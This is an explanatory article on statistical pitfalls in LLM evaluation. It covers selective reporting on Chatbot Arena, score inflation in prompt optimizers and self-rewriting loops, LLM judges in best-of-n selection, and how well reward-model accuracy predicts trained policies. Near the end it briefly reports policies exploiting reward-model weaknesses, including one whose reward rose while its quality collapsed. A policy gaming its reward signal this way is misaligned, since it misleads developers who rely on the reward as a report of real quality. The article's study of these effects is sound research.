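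Companies can add to this luck by choosing which scores to publish. LMArena's Chatbot Arena shows users two anonymous answers, asks which is better, and turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry formula. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested many versions privately and published only the result for the one they released. It counted 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models.

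Singh and several coauthors work at Cohere, which also submits models to the Arena. To measure the benefit of private testing, they submitted two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. They also simulated the benefit of testing more variants, but reported inconsistent gains of about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary and about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text.

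In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the simulated gain depends on a spread of ratings that the researchers chose arbitrarily. LMArena itself estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. It adds that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, and that any company may test several variants.

A rough calculation supports LMArena's figure for variants that are equally good. In ratings of this kind, a 400-point lead usually means 10-to-1 odds of winning. After 3,000 votes, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, or about 6 rating points. The best of 50 such ratings is on average 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 14 points. A gain of 50 or 100 points would require variants that differ in quality, and most of that gain would be a real improvement as judged by Arena voters. LMArena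 considers it good to help companies find their best model.

The leaderboard can still mislead people who compare companies. Even if two companies develop equally good models on average, the one that tries 27 variants benefits from more luck and a wider choice than the one that tries a single model. New votes gradually remove the effect of luck. If luck inflates a rating by 11 points after the first 3,000 votes, another 3,000 votes reduce the inflation to about 5.5 points. If a company had tested more than 10 models in parallel, LMArena planned to label its rating "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had arrived.

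An advantage gained by training on Arena data persists when new votes are collected. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replies that the result may not carry over to human voters, because ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a language model as its judge.

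### Tuning on the benchmark itself

Developers also use benchmark questions to create the options they choose from. An automatic prompt optimizer tests a prompt, uses the failures to write new prompts, and tests those on the same questions. The questions therefore shape the prompts as well as the choice among them, so a prompt's score may be too high even before the final selection. Researchers have proposed limiting what each test reveals. The Ladder, for example, reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin.

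Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, instead change how developers report the result of the search and leave the search itself unchanged. Their method, SIREN, has four steps.

1. Run the optimizer with a fixed budget and freeze a shortlist of prompts, 6 or 10 in their experiments.
2. Take a separate pool of questions and split it at random into two halves.
3. Use the scores on one half to give each prompt a weight, with more weight for higher scores, and compute the weighted average of the scores on the other half.
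4. Repeat with new splits, ten in their experiments, and average the results.

The optimizer can reuse its own questions any number of times, because SIREN never uses them. SIREN reuses the evaluation questions, since a question can help set the weights in one split and measure performance in another. A bootstrap estimates the resulting uncertainty by varying each question's influence, without rerunning the optimizer.

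Xu, Zhang and colleagues prove that the confidence intervals are valid for large numbers of questions if the shortlist is fixed and the weighting rule is smooth. The proof doesn't cover rerunning the search and getting a different shortlist. In simulations, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value between 93.9% and 95.9% of the time. With ten prompts, the intervals averaged 5.5 points wide for 500 questions and 2.7 points for 2,000. When the method gave all the weight to the top prompt, coverage fell to 89.8% near a tie, because a tiny change in the scores could change which prompt was chosen.

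In experiments with eleven open models on mathematics and law questions, the winning prompt's score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above SIREN's target. Much of that gap exists because the two numbers measure different things. The weighting rule in these experiments gives a prompt that scores 10 points higher than another only about 1.1 times the other's weight, so SIREN's target is close to the plain average of the shortlist. Most developers would deploy only the winner. When Xu, Zhang and colleagues compared each method with its own target on fresh data, the average error was 0.22 points for the winner's score and 0.24 for SIREN. With at most ten finalists and over a thousand new questions, reporting the best score was about as accurate as using SIREN.

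### Models that rewrite their own instructions

The problem is much larger when a developer keeps tuning on the same few questions. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studies models that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model is given its current instruction and four of its mistakes, and writes four new versions. The loop scores these on a selection set, which stays the same for all 20 rounds, and keeps the best one if it beats the current version. Hu and Tang also measured accuracy on 600 questions that the loop never used.

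The main study followed a plan written in advance and tested two small Qwen models on three tasks: classifying questions (TREC), classifying bank customers' messages (Banking77) and solving grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The final selection-set score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. On Banking77 with 16 questions, the selection-set score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6.

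Hu and Tang predicted the inflation with a model much like the one behind shrinkage. If the true effects of the K rewrites in a round have variance τ² and the noise in comparing them has variance s², the best-scoring rewrite's gain is too high by an average of

(1 − w) × κ × √(τ² + s²), where w = τ²/(τ² + s²),

and κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal variables, 1.03 for four. If τ and s are both 7 points, the overstatement is 5.1 points.

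The loop accepts only rewrites that seem to be improvements, which makes the overstatement larger. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites in most settings actually improved on the current instruction. A rewrite that is one standard error worse can win only if luck raises its score by more than that, and when it wins, its score is on average 1.5 standard errors too high. The table compares the predicted overstatement, including this effect, with the observed overstatement for changes accepted in the first round.

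| Selection questions | Predicted (points) | Observed (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| 64 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| 256 | 1.3 | 0.1 |

The close match at 16 questions comes from errors that cancel. The prediction was too low on Banking77 (7.0, against an observed 12.9) and too high for the smaller model on TREC (5.9, against an observed 1.9).

In later rounds the gains were overstated less than the model predicts, by 5.2 points instead of 9.7 with 16 questions. A possible reason is what Hu and Tang call lock-in, where an instruction that scores well by luck is hard to replace. Suppose an instruction with a true accuracy of 60% happens to get 12 of 16 questions right. A rewrite with a true accuracy of 65% must get at least 13 right to replace it, and the chance is about 13% if the two scores are independent. Lock-in would protect the loop from some harmful changes but also make it reject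 real improvements. The experiments don't establish how often the loops rejected real improvements, since most of the ones they may have missed were too small to distinguish from noise. Drawing new selection questions every round didn't improve the final result in the one setting where Hu and Tang tried it.

They also tested stricter rules for accepting a change.

- A significance test (McNemar's) requires the rewrite to beat the current instruction by more than chance would explain.
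- A Bayesian rule shrinks the measured gain, using a prior from a pilot study.
- Select-then-confirm picks the best rewrite on half the questions and accepts it only if it also wins on the other half.

None of these rules reliably beat the simple one. With 16 questions, held-out gains were 2.1 points lower under the Bayesian rule and 1.6 points lower under select-then-confirm, though neither difference was statistically significant. The significance test lowered gains on TREC by 7.4 and 12.3 points, because with so few questions it rejects nearly every rewrite. A rewrite needs at least five wins and no losses to pass. In eight runs of the smaller model on TREC, the test accepted two changes, while the simple rule accepted 22.

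### When an inflated score still picks the best option

If every option has one unbiased score, the expected regret from choosing the highest is at most the winner's expected inflation, because the winning score is on average at least as high as the best option's true value. Based on the estimated inflation on SWE-bench Verified, a developer who picks a leader would lose at most about 0.9 points of accuracy on average. Near-tied models are hard to rank, but choosing the wrong one sacrifices little accuracy on tasks like those in the benchmark.

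The worse option can score higher if it gets more attempts. Suppose company A's variants all have a true accuracy of 70%, company B's all have 71%, and each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. If A reports the best of 20 variants and B tests only one, A's reported score averages 73% and B's averages 71%. If B also reports the best of 20, both averages are inflated equally and B's is higher.

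A search that can try more options may make up for noisier scores. Hu and Tang ran GEPA, a prompt optimizer, on TREC with selection sets of different sizes but the same total number of tests. With 16 questions, the reported gain was far larger than the real gain, but the real gain was still 18.5 points, about the same as the 19.0 points with 256. The smaller set let GEPA find 91 candidate programs instead of 9. MIPROv2, an optimizer that chose from a largely fixed list of instructions, did not have this advantage, and its real gain was 5.8 points with 16 questions and 11.4 with 256.

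Inflated scores do the most harm when the developer could have kept the original. On Banking77 with 16 questions, MIPROv2's scores implied a gain of 5 points, but the prompts it returned were 1.6 points worse than the original. Comparing the original and final versions on fresh questions removes this bias. In Hu and Tang's loops with 16 selection questions, checking the result on 64 fresh questions reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still almost as large as the average real gain of 6.2 points, so a developer would need a few hundred fresh questions to tell whether a small improvement was real.

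## Picking one answer from several with a judge

In best-of-n sampling, a judge typically scores each answer only once, so its errors don't average out. The result therefore depends on how well single scores separate answers to the same prompt. By contrast, a developer comparing prompts on a benchmark can average each prompt's score over hundreds of questions.

Recovery measures how well the judge chooses. It is the judge's gain over random selection divided by the gain from perfect selection. If a random answer is worth 0.60 on average, the best answer 0.80 and the judge's pick 0.65, recovery is 0.05/0.20, or 25%.

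### A normal model of best-of-n

Suppose the n answers to a prompt have true qualities q drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ². The judge's score is s = q + e, where e is independent normal noise with variance σ². The correlation between score and quality is then

ρ = τ / √(τ² + σ²).

The judge orders two answers correctly when the difference in their scores has the same sign as the difference in their qualities. These differences also have correlation ρ. After rescaling, they behave like the coordinates of a randomly pointing arrow along two lines that meet at an angle of arccos(ρ). The coordinates have opposite signs when the arrow falls in either of two wedges of that angle, which together make up arccos(ρ)/π of the circle. Therefore

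ranking accuracy = 1 − arccos(ρ)/π.

Recovery follows from the shrinkage formula, whose weight w here is τ²/(τ² + σ²), or ρ². The winning score averages κ√(τ² + σ²), where κ is again the expected maximum of n standard normal variables. Multiplying this by ρ² gives the winner's average quality, ρκτ. Perfect selection would give an average quality of κτ and random selection would give zero, so recovery is ρ for any n.

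| Ranking accuracy | Recovery (ρ) | Winner's average score ÷ its average quality (1/ρ²) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 31% | 10.5 |
| 70% | 59% | 2.9 |
| 75% | 71% | 2.0 |
| 80% | 81% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 95% | 1.1 |

A judge that misranks a quarter of all pairs still achieves 71% of the possible gain, because most of its mistakes are between answers of similar quality. With four answers and τ = 1, perfect selection gains 1.03 and the judge gains 0.73, but the winning score averages 1.46, twice the judge's real gain.

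The model depends on several assumptions.

- Quality and noise are normal, so ties never happen and very large errors are rare. If large errors are common, true quality can even fall as n grows.
- The noise has the same spread for every answer and is unrelated to features such as length.
- The answers are independent draws from one distribution.
- The correlation ρ is the same for every prompt.
- Scores are on the same scale as quality. Only the last column of the table needs this, so the other results also apply to reward models, whose scale is arbitrary.

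### Agreement within and between prompts

The ρ in this model is a correlation calculated across answers to the same prompt. Developers more often report the correlation across all answers to all prompts. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports both for 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with four answers to each. Two answers came from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model, one from that model with a different system prompt, and one from a larger Llama. A GPT-5 judge scored each answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared the scores with a stored reference label for each answer.

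The overall correlation was 0.47, but only 0.27 within prompts. Recovery was 21.0%. The judge picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random selection.

To see where the difference comes from, split each score into the average for its prompt and the answer's deviation from that average, and do the same for the reference labels. Differences between prompts account for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. Some prompts get poor answers from every model, and the judge partly notices this. The overall correlation is the sum of two terms:

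r(between) × √(0.74 × 0.81) + r(within) × √(0.26 × 0.19).

With r(within) = 0.27, the second term is only 0.06, so the first must be about 0.41. A judge that was equally good at recognizing difficult prompts but couldn't distinguish between answers to the same prompt would still have an overall correlation of 0.41. If it ranked those answers perfectly, the correlation would rise only to about 0.63.

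Landesberg gives an example with four answers worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. Perfect selection returns 0.90. If the judge gives all four the same score, selection is random and returns about 0.74 on average. If a second prompt has four answers each worth 0.60 less, and the judge gives every answer the average value for its prompt, the correlation between scores and true values across the eight answers is about 0.96. Selection within each prompt is still random, so recovery is zero.

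Researchers in machine translation had already met this problem. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) distinguishes correlations that pool all translations from those that group them by source sentence or by translation system. *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues, 2024) reports pooled and source-grouped correlations for English-German translations. Comparing only translations of the same text lowered the correlation between xCOMET-XL, a leading metric, and human ratings from 0.71 to 0.46, and to 0.25 when those translations had no major errors. But for BLEU, an older metric that counts matching phrases, grouping raised the correlation from 0.19 to 0.30.

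### Ties

With a within-prompt correlation of 0.27, the normal model predicts a recovery of 27%, 6 percentage points more than Landesberg observed. Ties are the most likely reason for the gap. The judge used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. In 99% of cases, at least two answers shared the top score, so the final choice was partly random.

Ties also make ranking accuracy hard to interpret. Where both the judge and the labels had a preference, they agreed on 67.6% of pairs, which would imply a recovery of about 53% under the normal model. Counting a tied score as half right lowers the accuracy to 55.2% and the implied recovery to about 16%. The observed recovery was 21.0%, much closer to the estimate that includes ties, so a developer who leaves out ties when measuring accuracy could greatly overestimate the recovery from best-of-n.

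A finer scale may not help much. In a simulation by Landesberg, rounding continuous scores to 20 levels lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%. The real judge probably produces more ties because it gives most of the reasonable answers one of a few scores. On 500 prompts, scoring each answer five times and averaging the scores reduced ties for first place from 99% to 29%, but the judge picked the best answer only 3 percentage points more often.

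Recalibrating the scores without changing their order helps even less, because the same answer still scores highest. Across five judges, this kind of recalibration raised the overall correlation by an average of 23% but lowered recovery by 0.3 points. Adding answer length to the recalibration broke some ties and raised recovery by 2.6 points, although it made the judges wrong more often on pairs where they had a preference.

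A developer can also pay for a better judge on some prompts. The benefit is the chance that the first judge picked wrongly times the loss from a wrong pick. The gap between the top two scores is a poor guide to this benefit because it is nearly always zero. Landesberg found that asking the judge for a 95% confidence interval works better. When a quarter of the prompts got reference labels, choosing those with the widest intervals achieved 26% of the improvement that an ideal choice would achieve over a random one, while choosing by score gap achieved 5%. The intervals were useful for this decision even though they were badly calibrated, containing the reference value only 74% of the time.

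### Five judges and other sets of answers

Landesberg repeated the test with five other judges on 500 of the prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Tied pairs | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 25% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 60% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 58% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55% | 23.8% |
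| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 61% | 18.6% |

The normal model does well here, since recovery is within about 6 points of the within-prompt correlation for every judge. A developer who relied on the overall correlation would expect 11 to 23 points too much recovery. However, the overall correlation ranks the five judges in the same order as recovery does, so a developer who used it only to choose among them would have chosen well. The within-prompt correlation swaps Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini.

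The model's predictions are less accurate on other data. On 300 prompts from *RewardBench 2*, the within-prompt correlation was 0.63 and recovery was 86.7%. Most of those prompts have a single right answer, so quality is far from normally distributed. On HelpSteer2, which has two answers per prompt, the correlation was almost the same but recovery was 49.5%. In a pilot closer to ordinary best-of-n, with four answers per prompt from one model, the within-prompt correlation was 0.29 but recovery was only 2.2%. The pilot had just 24 prompts, so the true figure could be very different.

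Recovery also depends on which answers the judge chooses from. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt in the main study, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at separating the four reasonable answers. A test of best-of-n should therefore use answers like those the deployed system will produce.

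### Asking the judge to compare answers

A judge that gives two answers the same score may still rank one higher when it compares them directly. In Landesberg's test on 7,000 pairs, direct comparison reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised best-of-2 recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. In 3,662 pairs, the separate scores were tied but the reference labels differed. The judge chose one answer in 97.9% of these pairs, and 78.5% of its choices were right.

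Both recovery figures are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs contained a deliberately unhelpful answer that was easy to reject. The answers in these pairs also differ widely in quality, so each pair affects recovery more than a typical pair does.

Four answers make six pairs to compare, and a simple rule is to pick the answer that wins the most comparisons. The evidence is mixed on whether this works better than scoring each answer separately.

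| Best-of-4 test | Prompts | Recovery, separate scores | Recovery, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, mostly incomplete sets of comparisons | 3,741 | 20.7% | 51.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, all six comparisons | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5, all six comparisons | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

The complete tests better match how a developer would use the method. Comparisons did worse in both tests and used more than twice as many tokens. But the tests were small, so a developer would have to try both methods on their own task.

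Strangely, GPT-5's separate scores recovered 20.7% in one test and 79.8% in another, and Landesberg doesn't explain the difference. The reference labels came from an earlier project, probably the one described in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), in which GPT-5 supplied the labels for a very similar dataset of 4,961 Arena prompts. If the main study used those labels, its recovery figures measure agreement with a model instead of with people. A GPT-5 judge should also have agreed with those labels closely, which makes its results more puzzling. The exact figures from the main study therefore deserve some caution. The gap between overall and within-prompt correlation is better supported, since it also appears with other judges and on mathematics problems with objectively correct answers.

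### Finding the best of a larger set

A judge that does well on pairs may still rarely find the best of several answers. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested judges on the work of AI research agents, which search for information and write reports with citations. They used a language model to insert one flaw into an agent's report or the record of its steps, and two annotators checked each edit. A judge succeeded on a pair if it scored the original strictly higher than the flawed version.

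The judges' best success rates were 45.7% for reasoning steps, 54.5% for tool use and 47.5% for final reports. Random guessing without ties would succeed half the time, but a tie counts as a failure. Qwen3-32B succeeded on none of the 140 reasoning pairs, presumably because it gave both versions the same score. Judges did better when they scored only the edited step. GPT-5.4's success rate on reasoning rose from 37.1% to 55.7%. However, a developer who doesn't know where the flaw is would have to score every step.

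Wang and colleagues then asked judges to pick the original from a set that also contained four to seven flawed versions. Accuracy was lower than on pairs, especially for records of steps, which are long and hard to compare.

Some of this drop would happen with any imperfect judge. Random selection is right half the time with two options, but only a fifth to an eighth of the time with five to eight. The chance of picking the best answer also falls as n grows in the normal model, while recovery stays the same. The loss from a wrong pick may also be small. One inserted flaw was a grammatical error, "admit" instead of "admits", while another made a scientific claim false by replacing one selenium compound with a different one. Both mistakes count equally toward accuracy, so recovery would be a better measure of how much quality is lost by using these judges.

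### When overall agreement is the right measure

Overall correlation suits decisions that compare answers to different prompts. If a company sends the lowest-scoring 1% of a day's answers to human reviewers, a judge that recognizes which prompts went badly is useful, even if it can't rank several answers to the same prompt. Landesberg thinks overall measures are often appropriate for ranking whole models too, because averaging over many prompts removes most of the noise.

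In the normal model, a judge with a within-prompt correlation of 0.27 orders only about 59% of answer pairs correctly. Suppose one model's answers are better than another's by 0.2 standard deviations on average, and both models answer the same 5,000 prompts. The difference between their average scores then has a standard error of about 0.07, so the judge ranks the better model higher more than 99% of the time. This requires the judge's average error to be the same for both models. If it overrates the worse model by 0.3 standard deviations relative to the better one, it will probably rank the worse model higher, and adding prompts will make that mistake more likely.

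Landesberg and Narayan recalibrate the judge on a small set of reference labels and check, for each model, whether the remaining errors average zero. Across their experiments, the recalibrated averages ranked 94% of model pairs correctly. The check also caught a deliberately unhelpful model whose answers the recalibrated judge overrated by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Real judges differ greatly in this kind of bias. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges compare 4,000 pairs of answers on which Arena users had voted. Every judge agreed only weakly with individual votes, with a median Cohen's kappa of 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement is noise in the votes, since each came from a single user. When the nine models were ranked, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each put 34 of the 36 model pairs in the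 same order as the voters. GPT-6 Luna matched the voters on only 21 pairs, and it rated Anthropic's models much more favourably than they did.

The voters had a clear favourite in 23 pairs of models. Twenty-five verdicts from Haiku or Flash-Lite were enough to identify the favourite reliably in 22 of these pairs, while doing so with human votes took at least 50 votes in eight of the pairs. Luna could not reliably identify the favourite in 16 of the 23 pairs at any sample size tested, up to 100 verdicts. These results measure agreement with Arena voters, who may not always prefer the better answer.

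A judge may be accurate on single answers and good at ranking very different models, yet still rank similar models poorly. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* that judges' accuracy at choosing the better of two answers did not always match their usefulness for ranking models. A strong judge's ranking of a varied group of models had a correlation above 0.9 with Chatbot Arena's, but agreement fell sharply among models of similar quality. Developers face this harder case whenever they compare checkpoints from the same training run.

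## How well reward-model accuracy predicts the trained policy

For best-of-n sampling, the normal model gives a formula that converts ranking accuracy into recovery. The result of training is harder to predict, because the policy's answers move away from those the reward model was tested on. Researchers have therefore tested the link directly by measuring the accuracy of several reward models, training a policy with each, and checking whether the more accurate ones produce better policies. Each reward model requires its own training run, so most of these studies compare ten or fewer.

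### Ten reward models with flipped labels

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They used the same set of about 105,000 preference pairs for all ten but flipped a different share of the labels for each. Because the true quality of an answer can't be looked up, they treated each reward model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect proxies, which gives 90 combinations. They optimized a Llama 3 policy for each reward model in two ways: best-of-n with n = 1,280, and proximal policy optimization (PPO) with no KL penalty.

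They measured the result with what they call the normalised drop ratio:

(J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π*) − J(π₀)).

J is the average true reward, π₀ the starting policy, π the policy optimized for the proxy, and π* the policy optimized in the same way for the true reward. If π₀ averages 2, π* averages 6 and π averages 5, the ratio is (5 − 2)/(6 − 2) = 0.75. For best-of-n, the ratio equals recovery. The ratio is higher when the policy is better, although Wen and colleagues present it as an estimate of regret. A positive correlation between accuracy and the ratio therefore means that more accurate reward models led to better policies.

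| Relation between accuracy and outcome | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Mean reciprocal rank of the most accurate proxy's policy | 0.63 | 0.52 |

Spearman's and Kendall's correlations both measure how closely two rankings match. Kendall's is the share of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. Without ties, a Kendall's correlation of 0.66 means that 83% of pairs are in the same order by accuracy and by outcome, and 0.47 means that 73% are. The last row scores the choice of the most accurate proxy. The score is 1 if that proxy's policy is the best of the nine, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on. Picking a proxy at random would score 0.31 on average.

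The choice of test data affected these correlations. Under best-of-n, the result on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics prompts, but only 0.24 to 0.34 with accuracy on other kinds of prompt. Under PPO, matching the subject didn't help. The result on chat prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on safety prompts, but only 0.35 with accuracy on chat prompts. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompt influence one another during PPO, since every update changes the same policy.

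Testing a reward model on answers from the policy it will train was not consistently better than testing it on another model's answers. Accuracy on answers from the Llama 3 policy had a correlation of 0.64 with best-of-n results and 0.65 with PPO results. For answers from Vicuna, an older model, the correlations were 0.70 and 0.53. The quality of the answers in each pair seemed to matter more than their source. For PPO, the most informative pairs had a preferred answer near the top of the true ranking, probably because PPO moves the policy towards such answers. For best-of-n, pairs with a preferred answer from the middle of the ranking were more informative.

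Testing on five answers per prompt instead of two also raised the correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. *RewardBench*'s original pairs had given a higher correlation for best-of-n (0.75) and a lower one for PPO (0.61). With the number of human comparisons held fixed, extra answers per prompt still helped for best-of-n but gave no clear benefit for PPO.

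Calibration error, the gap between the preference probabilities implied by a reward model's scores and the observed frequencies, barely predicted the outcome. Its correlation with the outcome was 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO. A weak correlation is unsurprising for best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores, but more surprising for PPO, which also uses the distances between them.

With PPO, a moderate KL penalty made accuracy a better guide to the overall order of the policies but a worse guide to the best one. The Spearman correlation was 0.48 with no penalty, 0.50 with a penalty of 0.01, 0.67 with 0.05, and 0.63 with 0.10. Over the same range, the mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.52 to 0.38, which is not far above chance. The main experiment used the same reward models, also with no penalty, but found a correlation of 0.61 rather than 0.48. The paper doesn't explain this difference.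 It suggests that correlations of this kind can shift by 0.1 or more for reasons unrelated to the reward models.

### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

In Wen and colleagues' experiment, both the reward models' errors and the true reward were artificial. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used nine downloadable reward models and asked people to judge the trained policies.

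They started with 8,000 prompts and sampled 16 answers to each from Llama 3.1 8B. Each reward model scored all the answers. For each prompt, the answer it scored highest became the chosen answer, and an answer at a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. The draw was the same for every reward model. They then trained nine copies of Llama on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one and uses no reward model during training. Over six days in September 2024, Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 votes on answers from these nine models and three untrained ones.

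The table compares the resulting Arena ratings with two measures from Frick and colleagues' benchmark, which contains 16,038 earlier Arena votes on answers from 20 models. Pairwise accuracy is the share of individual votes that a reward model predicts correctly. The model-ranking correlation measures how closely the ranking of the 20 models by the reward model's scores matches the voters' ranking.

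| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy | Model-ranking correlation | Arena rating after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1,216 |
| Athene 8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1,209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1,204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1,200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1,189 |
| (Llama 3.1 8B without this training) | – | – | 1,178 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1,176 |
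| Skywork Gemma 27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1,173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1,173 |
| Nemotron 340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1,172 |

Four of the nine trained models have lower ratings than the model they started from. Each rating has a 95% interval of about ±10 points, so these four could be slightly worse or slightly better than the original. But the votes rule out a large benefit, even though all four reward models were popular and scored well on *RewardBench*.

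Pairwise accuracy was the best predictor among the measures that Frick and colleagues compared. From the figures in the table, its correlation with the Arena rating is about 0.71. The model-ranking correlation was almost useless as a predictor. Skywork Gemma 27B was the best of the nine reward models at ranking whole models and the worst at predicting single votes, and its policy was among the weakest. This fits how DPO used the scores, since each training pair depended on the ranking of 16 answers to one prompt, not on averages over thousands of prompts.

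Scores on *RewardBench* correlated negatively with the outcome. This is limited evidence against the benchmark, because the nine reward models were chosen partly for their high scores on it, so their scores differed little. Some of those differences may also have come from tuning to the benchmark. Malik and colleagues later found that scores on *RewardBench* and *RewardBench 2* agreed less for other developers' reward models than for their own, and they suspect that some developers had optimized for the older benchmark.

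Frick and colleagues obtained their highest correlation, 0.80, by judging each reward model mainly on its weakest categories of prompt instead of its average. They suggest that the policy can exploit a weakness in any one area during training. This is plausible, but the optimizer's curse also applies to choosing a predictor. One of their comparisons alone covers seven measures in seven categories, with only nine outcomes to predict. If 49 measures were unrelated to the outcome and to one another, the best would typically still have a correlation of about 0.7. The real measures overlap heavily, which leaves less room for luck, and plain accuracy was the obvious candidate before anyone saw the results. Its correlation is therefore much more secure than the advantage of 0.80 over 0.71.

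Even the 0.71 correlation depends on two reward models, Athene 70B and Athene 8B, which lead in both accuracy and rating. Several of the benchmark's researchers helped to build them. Among the other seven, the correlation is about 0.28. Accuracy here may also partly measure a preference for longer answers that the reward models share with voters, since a rule that always prefers the longer answer predicts 59.8% of the votes and outperforms three of the nine reward models. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena ratings for style, the correlations with human-preference measures fell slightly.

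### Strong prediction for best-of-n, a plateau for PPO

In the largest test, Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models for best-of-16 sampling. The answers came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model trained on example replies but not yet on preferences. The tasks covered mathematics, coding, instruction following, factual questions, general reasoning and chat. A reward model's average score on *RewardBench 2* had a correlation of 0.87 with the average result on these tasks. Factuality scores were the most predictive, and mathematics scores were especially predictive of results on mathematics and coding tasks.

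They then used 17 of the reward models to train the same Tulu model with PPO. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and its developers' DPO-trained version averaged 60.3. Reward models with low benchmark scores generally produced weaker policies, but those with *RewardBench 2* accuracy anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies about as good as the DPO version.

Some reward models with even higher scores did worse. They were built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while the policy was a Tulu model. Tulu 3 and Llama Instruct start from the same base model and differ only in their later training, so even a fairly closely related model was a poor match. Reward models trained on one popular preference dataset, whose prompts differed from those used in PPO, also did worse. The drop remained when Malik and colleagues tried a smaller KL penalty. Other benchmarks also predicted best-of-n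 results well and PPO results poorly.

They conclude that a developer should apply the recipe behind a high-scoring reward model to their own base model instead of downloading the reward model. All 17 runs used the same policy, so they don't establish how general the lineage effect is. A reward model from another family can still help, since Frick and colleagues got one of their best policies using InternLM2 7B, which has no connection to Llama. Their use of DPO may explain this, because the reward model only scored answers from the original policy.

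The reported PPO results are also somewhat favourable to every reward model, because Malik and colleagues took the best intermediate checkpoint across several training settings. A reward model whose policy was briefly good and then got much worse would look as good as one whose training was stable throughout. This may have contributed to the plateau.

### Similar accuracy, opposite results

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of two reward models that a benchmark can't separate. The two are Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose model, and RRM-32B, a model trained specifically for judging. Both are generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before picking the better answer.

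| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy on *RewardBench 2*, in pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy on the Arena votes from Frick and colleagues | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Average quality of the policy during training | Kept improving | Collapsed |

Both runs trained Qwen3-8B as the policy, with the same set-up. Reward rose steadily under both reward models, but separate tests in science, coding, instruction following and general conversation showed that one policy was improving and the other was getting much worse.

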